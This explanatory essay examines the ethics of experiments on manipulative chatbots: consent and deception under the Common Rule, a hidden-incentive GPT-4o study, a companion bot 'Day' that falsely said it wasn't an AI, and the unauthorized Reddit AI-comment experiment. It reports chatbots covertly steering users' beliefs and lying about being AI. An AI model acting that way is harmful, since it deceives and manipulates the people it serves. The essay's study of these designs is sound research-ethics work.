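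Real models have moved further in this direction on some tasks than on others. In Kopka's tests, newer ChatGPT models were no better overall at advising people when to seek care. In Costello's experiments, three newer models raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than GPT-4o had, though they were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be if someone used it to mislead people.

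Some results should carry over to newer models better than others. Shaw and Nave decided in advance when their chatbot would be wrong, so their findings don't depend on GPT-4o's accuracy, though they do depend on how well it argued for its wrong answers. Results about learning may carry over even better. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the model the correct solutions, and people who used it still did worse when they later worked without it. A more accurate model wouldn't remove that problem, and a model that can do more of the work might make it worse. For all of these effects, the direction is more likely to carry over than the size.

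The direct way to find out is to randomize people among four arms, the old and new models, each with and without the safeguard. The quantity of interest is

Change in the safeguard's effect = (safeguard − plain) with the new model − (safeguard − plain) with the old model

This comparison requires a large trial. Detecting a five-point effect with one model took about 2,500 independent answers in the earlier example, and detecting a five-point difference between two effects takes about 10,000. The old model also has to be available, and companies often withdraw theirs. If the original trial includes an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, researchers can keep a copy and make the comparison years later.

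## What do researchers owe the participants?

Researchers who plant wrong answers or give a chatbot a hidden goal can't tell participants everything in advance, because people who know about the trick stop behaving like ordinary users. Suppose a chatbot with a hidden goal moves people's beliefs by ten points, and a safeguard cuts that to four. If the researchers describe the goal beforehand, participants may all be on guard, and their beliefs may move by three points with or without the safeguard. The safeguard would look useless even though it would protect people outside the trial.

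But researchers who conceal the goal change people's beliefs without their knowledge, which these safeguards should prevent. A franker warning might also distort the results less than researchers fear. In Li and colleagues' simulated office tasks, people missed most of the attacks even after seeing a disclaimer. To measure a warning's effect, researchers could give a random half of the participants a franker consent form and compare how much the chatbot influences each half.

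### When researchers may deceive people

At most universities, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews a study before it starts. Research that a US federal agency conducts, funds or regulates comes under the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many agencies share. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB needs at least five members, including one from outside science and one with no ties to the institution. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge.

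The researchers must normally also obtain informed consent. This means people agree to take part after learning the study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks, and they can leave at any time without penalty.

Many of the rules depend on whether a study involves more than minimal risk. A risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. This standard is awkward for research on manipulation because, if manipulative chatbots become an ordinary part of life, researchers could expose people to more manipulation and still call the risk minimal.

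Researchers can conceal a study's purpose in two ways under the Common Rule. The easier one is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which spares them the full review. It has these conditions:

- The participants are adults who agree in advance to the intervention and the data collection.
- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive.
- It is unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect, and the researchers have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing.
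- The researchers collect only spoken or written answers, including typed ones, or audio and video recordings.
- Nobody can readily identify participants from the data, or disclosure would not damage them, or an IRB has checked the privacy protections.
- If the study involves deception about its nature or purpose, participants have agreed to take part after learning that they will be unaware of it or misled about it.

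The last condition describes authorized deception, in which people agree to be misled without knowing how. In recommendations that HHS (2017) published on applying the exemption, an advisory committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. Only the intervention has to be brief, so researchers could let people use a misleading model for an hour and test them a month later. Four weeks of daily use would not qualify. The committee decided that even two weeks of nightly background music in a nursing home, which it considered benign, was not brief.

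Even when participants agree to be deceived, a study may not qualify. In another of the committee's examples, students use a simulated dating app and the researchers arrange for everyone to be rejected. The students know that the researchers are withholding something, but the study still doesn't qualify because it is likely to humiliate them. By the same reasoning, a study of a chatbot with a hidden goal might qualify if the chatbot discusses supplements, but probably not if it exploits participants' loneliness.

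The other way is to ask an IRB to waive or alter the consent requirements. The board must find that the risk is minimal, that the research couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and that the change won't harm participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also give participants more information afterwards. If the board alters consent instead of waiving it, the researchers may leave out the study's purpose. They must still tell people whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part, which for many would include that a chatbot may try to mislead them.

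After a study that involved deception, researchers normally debrief participants, telling them what was done and correcting any false beliefs the study may have left.

### A chatbot with a hidden incentive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) report an experiment of this kind that an IRB approved. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK on Prolific. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, and rated the belief again.

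The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the chatbot. Two versions had a hidden incentive to steer people towards something harmful, such as sharing more data or depending on AI for company. Two had a hidden incentive meant to benefit the user, and two had none. Some versions also tailored their replies to the participant's profile.

| Told at the start | Concealed during the study | Told at the end |
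|---|---|---|
| They would talk to an AI system for part of a 20- to 30-minute session | The chatbot might have a hidden incentive and use manipulative tactics | Which incentive and condition they had been given |
| Some messages might contain mild persuasion or emotional topics | The study was about covert influence | The purpose of the research |
| They could stop at any time, and some details would come only at the end | The chatbot might use their answers to tailor its persuasion | How to contact the researchers and the IRB |

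To limit the risk to participants, Shen and colleagues excluded self-harm, illegal activity, explicit threats and severe coercion. They also asked participants not to give names, addresses or passwords. They acknowledge that avoiding high stakes may have led them to underestimate how strongly a chatbot can manipulate people.

The researchers call the deception authorized, but the consent form gave participants little warning of it. The form said that the researchers would "not describe all study details up front". Most people would take this to mean an undisclosed hypothesis, not a chatbot that might work against them. The researchers also collected details of people's personality, moral values, income and relationships, and the form didn't mention that the chatbot might use them. It could have said that the AI might have instructions that the researchers would reveal only at the end. Every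 participant would have read the same sentence, so the comparison between versions would still have been fair.

The deception affected people's beliefs. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would shift towards the harmful belief. After revealing the incentive, the researchers asked participants whether it was morally wrong but didn't ask them to rate the belief a third time, so the study can't show whether the debriefing undid the change. Costello and colleagues could show this when they corrected people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling someone that a chatbot had a motive for praising risky investments doesn't refute its arguments. A debriefing should also answer those arguments, and repeating the rating would take only a few seconds.

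### Revealing a chatbot's strategy in stages

Shen and colleagues revealed their deception all at once. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) revealed theirs in stages after a much longer study, which the ethics committee at ETH Zürich approved. Over about a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion the researchers had built. Participants knew that Day was a chatbot and that it imitated human behaviour.

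The participants didn't know that Day followed one of two strategies. It either pursued a subject in depth when the person tried to move on, or got "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies during the study, and 18 of the 22 participants experienced both. The system prompt also had Day present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it wasn't an AI.

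The disclosure took place in a 40-minute interview:

1. Participants reread their own conversations and pointed out anything notable, before learning anything about how Day worked.
2. They read anonymized excerpts from other people's conversations, which often led them to notice patterns in Day's behaviour.
3. The researchers showed them the profile Day had of them, its stored memories, its guidelines for talking to them, and its goals for each conversation.

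A full debriefing followed, and participants could withdraw their data or keep a copy. This order let the researchers record what people thought of Day before each disclosure. People who learn everything at once may misremember how much they had suspected. But it also extended the deception into the interview, because participants hadn't known they would see one another's messages.

Some participants felt empowered by the final disclosure, while others felt disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. Afterwards, 12 of the 22 wanted some control over Day, such as telling it not to dig so deep on days when they were tired. The study had no group that learned everything at once, so it can't show whether disclosing in stages is kinder. It does show that a debriefing can itself be upsetting, probably more so after a month of confiding in a chatbot than after ten messages. So researchers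 who run long studies should leave time to talk with participants and contact them again a few weeks later.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Unlike the people in both of those studies, the members of r/changemyview had not agreed to take part in research. This Reddit forum has 3.8 million members, who post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how a team from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies there between November 2024 and March 2025, to find out whether the replies could change people's minds. The team posted more than 1,700 replies, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

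The accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Ho (2025) reported that the researchers eventually notified the forum's moderators in what they called a "disclosure step". The moderators told the members in late April 2025.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) sets out both sides. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but defended the study:

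- People on this forum ask for arguments against their own views.
- The study would have been impossible if members had known that an AI wrote the comments.
- A researcher had read every comment before posting it, to make sure it wasn't harmful.
- The subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

The university at first took a similar view. It called the risks minimal and the insights important, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

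Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had also harmed the forum, because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators pointed out that they often help researchers who ask first. They added that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented.

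The critics have the stronger argument. Members had invited persuasion from people with real experiences and opinions. Comments written as an invented rape victim gave them false testimony they couldn't check, and the researcher who read those comments let them through. Tests on stored posts can't show whether a live reply changes someone's mind, so OpenAI's approach is only a partial substitute. But the researchers could have asked for volunteers who agreed to receive some replies from an AI over the next few months. The volunteers might have been warier than other members, but they wouldn't have known which replies came from the AI.

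A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article cited the ethicist Sissela Bok, who argued that a society can approve a type of secret, such as war plans, without knowing each one. Researchers could likewise ask a forum's members whether they would accept covert experiments in general. The reader expected them to say no, but that isn't a good reason to avoid asking.

The Common Rule presumably didn't apply to this Swiss study. If it had, the study wouldn't have qualified for the exemption, because nobody had agreed in advance. A waiver would have required minimal risk and no harm to members' rights and welfare, and the university and its critics disagreed about both.

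The university's ethics committee said it had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to Futurism's *Reddit Drama Escalates*. Retraction Watch later learned that the committee had also made recommendations that the researchers didn't follow. The study's leader received a formal warning. Under the Common Rule, an IRB could have made those recommendations a condition of approval, and the researchers would then have had to follow them or abandon the study.

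Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers apologized again, decided not to publish the results, and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee told Retraction Watch that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Members of the forum were therefore subjected to a study that produced little usable evidence beyond a preliminary draft that had already circulated.

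### Harm that takes months to appear

Deception is less of a problem in most long studies, where participants usually know they are using a chatbot and what for. The greater danger is that months of use will harm them in ways nobody can predict when they sign the consent form.

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will end a trial early. Under the Common Rule, researchers must, when appropriate, plan to monitor the data to keep participants safe, and an institutional review board can suspend a study linked to unexpected serious harm. But the researchers and the board have to decide how much harm justifies stopping.

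Average scores may reveal harm too late. In the earlier example of a trial with four groups of 250 people, researchers could estimate the loss of unaided skill to within about 4.4 points. If the true loss were one point after the first month, three after the second and seven after the third, monthly checks would probably miss it until the third month, when most of the damage would already have occurred.

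Checking for harm more often during a trial produces more false alarms. If a chatbot is harmless and researchers test at the 5% threshold in each of four months, they have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of about 1.8% for each test would bring the overall risk back to 5%, but would make real harm harder to detect. Since a false alarm would only end the trial early, researchers could reasonably keep the 5% threshold for harm and use the stricter one before declaring a benefit.

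If a chatbot triggers a serious delusion in one person in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 500 people has only a 39% chance of including even one case. Researchers should therefore also have rules for when to step in to help an individual participant. For example, a clinician could call anyone who reports losing sleep over the chatbot or believing that it has chosen them for a mission, and take them out of the trial if necessary.

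Some effects appear only after a study ends, as Zhao and colleagues found when they followed up with people who had given up AI. Harms could also be delayed, so researchers should get participants' permission at the start to contact them again, and set aside money to help them.

### Leaving one group without the safeguard

A fair test of a safeguard needs a group without it. Withholding the safeguard is easiest to justify when researchers don't know which group will do better. For many safeguards they don't know, because a delay or a warning can prevent as many right answers as wrong ones.

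In the Turkish school trial, practising mathematics with a plain chatbot lowered pupils' exam results, while practising with one that gave hints did little or no harm. The Common Rule has a separate exemption for research on normal educational practices that are unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn. Given the trial's results, researchers would struggle to claim this exemption for a term of practice with a plain chatbot. They could instead compare two kinds of hints, or use textbooks as the control.

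What participants would have done otherwise also matters, because the Common Rule requires IRBs to count only the risks that result from the research. Assigning people who already use an ordinary chatbot every day to keep using it adds little risk. Researchers do create a new risk if they give a chatbot for six months to people who have never used one, although such people are the most useful for measuring how a chatbot changes unaided skill.

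Researchers can eventually give everyone the safeguard by staggering when participants start using it, as in a stepped wedge trial, though those who get it last spend the longest without it. If convincing evidence appears partway through, from this trial or another, the researchers should tell participants. Under the Common Rule, consent forms should promise this when appropriate.

If people lose skill during a trial, researchers owe them a chance to regain it, through catch-up lessons for pupils or supervised practice for professionals. Researchers should make the offer to the whole group, because a loss measured as a difference between group averages can't be traced to particular people. The offer is a problem if the researchers also want to know whether skill returns without help. They can give a random half of the group the lessons straight away and the rest the same lessons a month later.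 This delays help for some people but shows whether the lessons work.

Lost skill can also hurt people outside the study. Doctors such as those in the colonoscopy study should take their unaided tests on recorded cases, since patients haven't agreed to be examined by someone whose skill the research may have reduced.

### Private conversations

Studies that last for months collect conversations that people would not post online. One of Yun's participants told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, and said it "can take my secrets to the grave". The researchers had transcripts of every conversation, used them in a second study, and showed excerpts to other participants. Everyone had consented to others possibly reading their messages, and the researchers had told them to write as if they were in a coffee shop, but participants could forget that advice over a month.

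Yun and colleagues partly addressed this by asking for consent again. Participants could withdraw their data at the end, and they approved the excerpts that appeared in the paper. This second consent is more meaningful than the first because participants know by then what they have written.

Chat records also describe people who never joined the study. In one published excerpt, a participant and Day discuss how emotionally tired the participant's partner is. Removing names may not protect these people, because a job, a small town and an illness can together be enough to identify someone.

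Other researchers need a study's conversations to check its results, but publishing them makes it harder for participants to withdraw their data. Shen and colleagues, who have made the conversations from their study public, told participants that they could withdraw their data at any time, but nobody can take back copies that others have already downloaded.

Researchers could collect less data by running software on each participant's device that counts things like requests for evidence and sends back only the totals. But then they couldn't check the counts. Biswas and Lin, for example, needed the text of the conversations to discover that one of their automated counts was probably too high. A reasonable compromise is to collect totals from everyone and ask a few volunteers to share their conversations so researchers can check the counts.

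### The people most at risk

The people whom a chatbot could harm most are often missing from these studies. The Common Rule doesn't require researchers to exclude them, but it calls for additional safeguards for participants who may be vulnerable to coercion, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people. The exemption for benign interventions covers only adults who can agree for themselves, so researchers can easily avoid the extra work by studying only those adults.

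Excluding vulnerable people from a study can make a dangerous chatbot look fairly safe. Suppose the chatbot shifts most people's beliefs by eight points, but shifts those of a vulnerable 5% by 40 points. The average over everyone is 9.6 points. A study that excludes the vulnerable group would find an average of eight, which is close to the true average, but would miss the 40-point shift.

Researchers can study these people without trying to manipulate them. They could recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily, add a safeguard for a random half, and have clinicians follow both groups. This exposes nobody to a more harmful chatbot than the one they had chosen. The control group would keep using the chatbot without the safeguard, so the clinicians must be free to step in.

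Researchers can also pay people to stop using a chatbot. When a reader doubted that many people would agree to a study that might give them delusions, Steinhardt pointed to the Facebook deactivation experiment, which removed a possible harm instead of adding one. But stopping isn't always safe. Yun and colleagues cite reports of "genuine grief" and serious mental health crises among users of companion chatbots after companies changed how the bots behaved. A study that asks dependent users to stop should therefore let them taper off and give them someone to call.

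### Companies that experiment on their users

A company that pays for its own experiments can often avoid ethics review, because the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that compares two chatbot personalities to see which keeps users talking longer may not be doing research under that definition, even though it is learning how to influence people.

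In the best-known example, Facebook showed nearly 700,000 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts for a week in 2012 to test whether moods spread between people. The users had agreed to the site's general terms but not to this study. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its IRB didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment.

A university researcher who wants to mislead 200 volunteers for an hour may need more permission than a company that changes how a chatbot talks to millions of people. ChatGPT alone has more than 700 million weekly users, according to Shen and colleagues. But companies could provide some of the best evidence on long-term effects, because their users make real decisions over months or years. Such studies would be much easier to defend if users opted in, an outside board had the power to stop an experiment, and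 companies published the results.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies as well as universities. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in similarly harmful ways. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

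The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university can still test a chatbot with a hidden goal. A company that tested manipulative tactics on its paying customers would struggle to claim that research was the sole purpose. The Act also exempts testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A lot of manipulation still falls outside the ban. A chatbot that persuades people to buy a slightly more expensive supplement probably doesn't cause significant harm, so a company could test which sales pitch works best without breaking Article 5.

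### Does this research help manipulators?

Even a study that treats its participants well could harm other people. One reader objected to Steinhardt's proposal, arguing that a good simulation of how AI affects people psychologically also shows how to use AI to affect them. Another thought the hardest part would be designing a test that detects dangerous influence but doesn't help anyone train a model to exert more of it.

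Steinhardt agreed that the concern was important, but thought the added danger was small. The simulations he has in mind measure short-term responses, and an unscrupulous company could already optimize for those directly on its own users. The main benefits of simulations are that they allow fair comparisons between models and don't require a large user base. He argued that both help independent evaluators more than they help large companies.

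This is a good answer for large companies, but it works less well for a political campaign, a fraud ring or a small firm. Like evaluators, these groups lack users to experiment on and would therefore gain from simulations. The answer also doesn't address what a manipulator can learn from trials on real people.

Would-be manipulators seem to have learned little from the trials so far. Shen and colleagues tested nine automated scores from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion, and only one was significantly, though weakly, related to how far people's beliefs moved. They also had four language models predict the change in each person's belief. The best had a typical error of about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change every time. A manipulator would gain little from a predictor this poor, but could use a much better one as a training target. Shen and colleagues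 published their data and the full instructions for all six chatbots, which lets others check the work and build defences but also saves a manipulator some effort.

Ethics committees are poorly placed to weigh this risk. Under HHS's text of the Common Rule, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Researchers, funders and journals therefore have to decide what to publish. They could publish how well each safeguard worked and share the most effective manipulative instructions only with people who have a reason to test defences against them. Restricting access would make the results harder to replicate, so it is worth doing only for instructions that work clearly better than what anyone could write in an afternoon. In Sabour's experiment, adding psychological tactics to a hidden incentive made almost no difference, so there may not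 yet be many instructions worth withholding.
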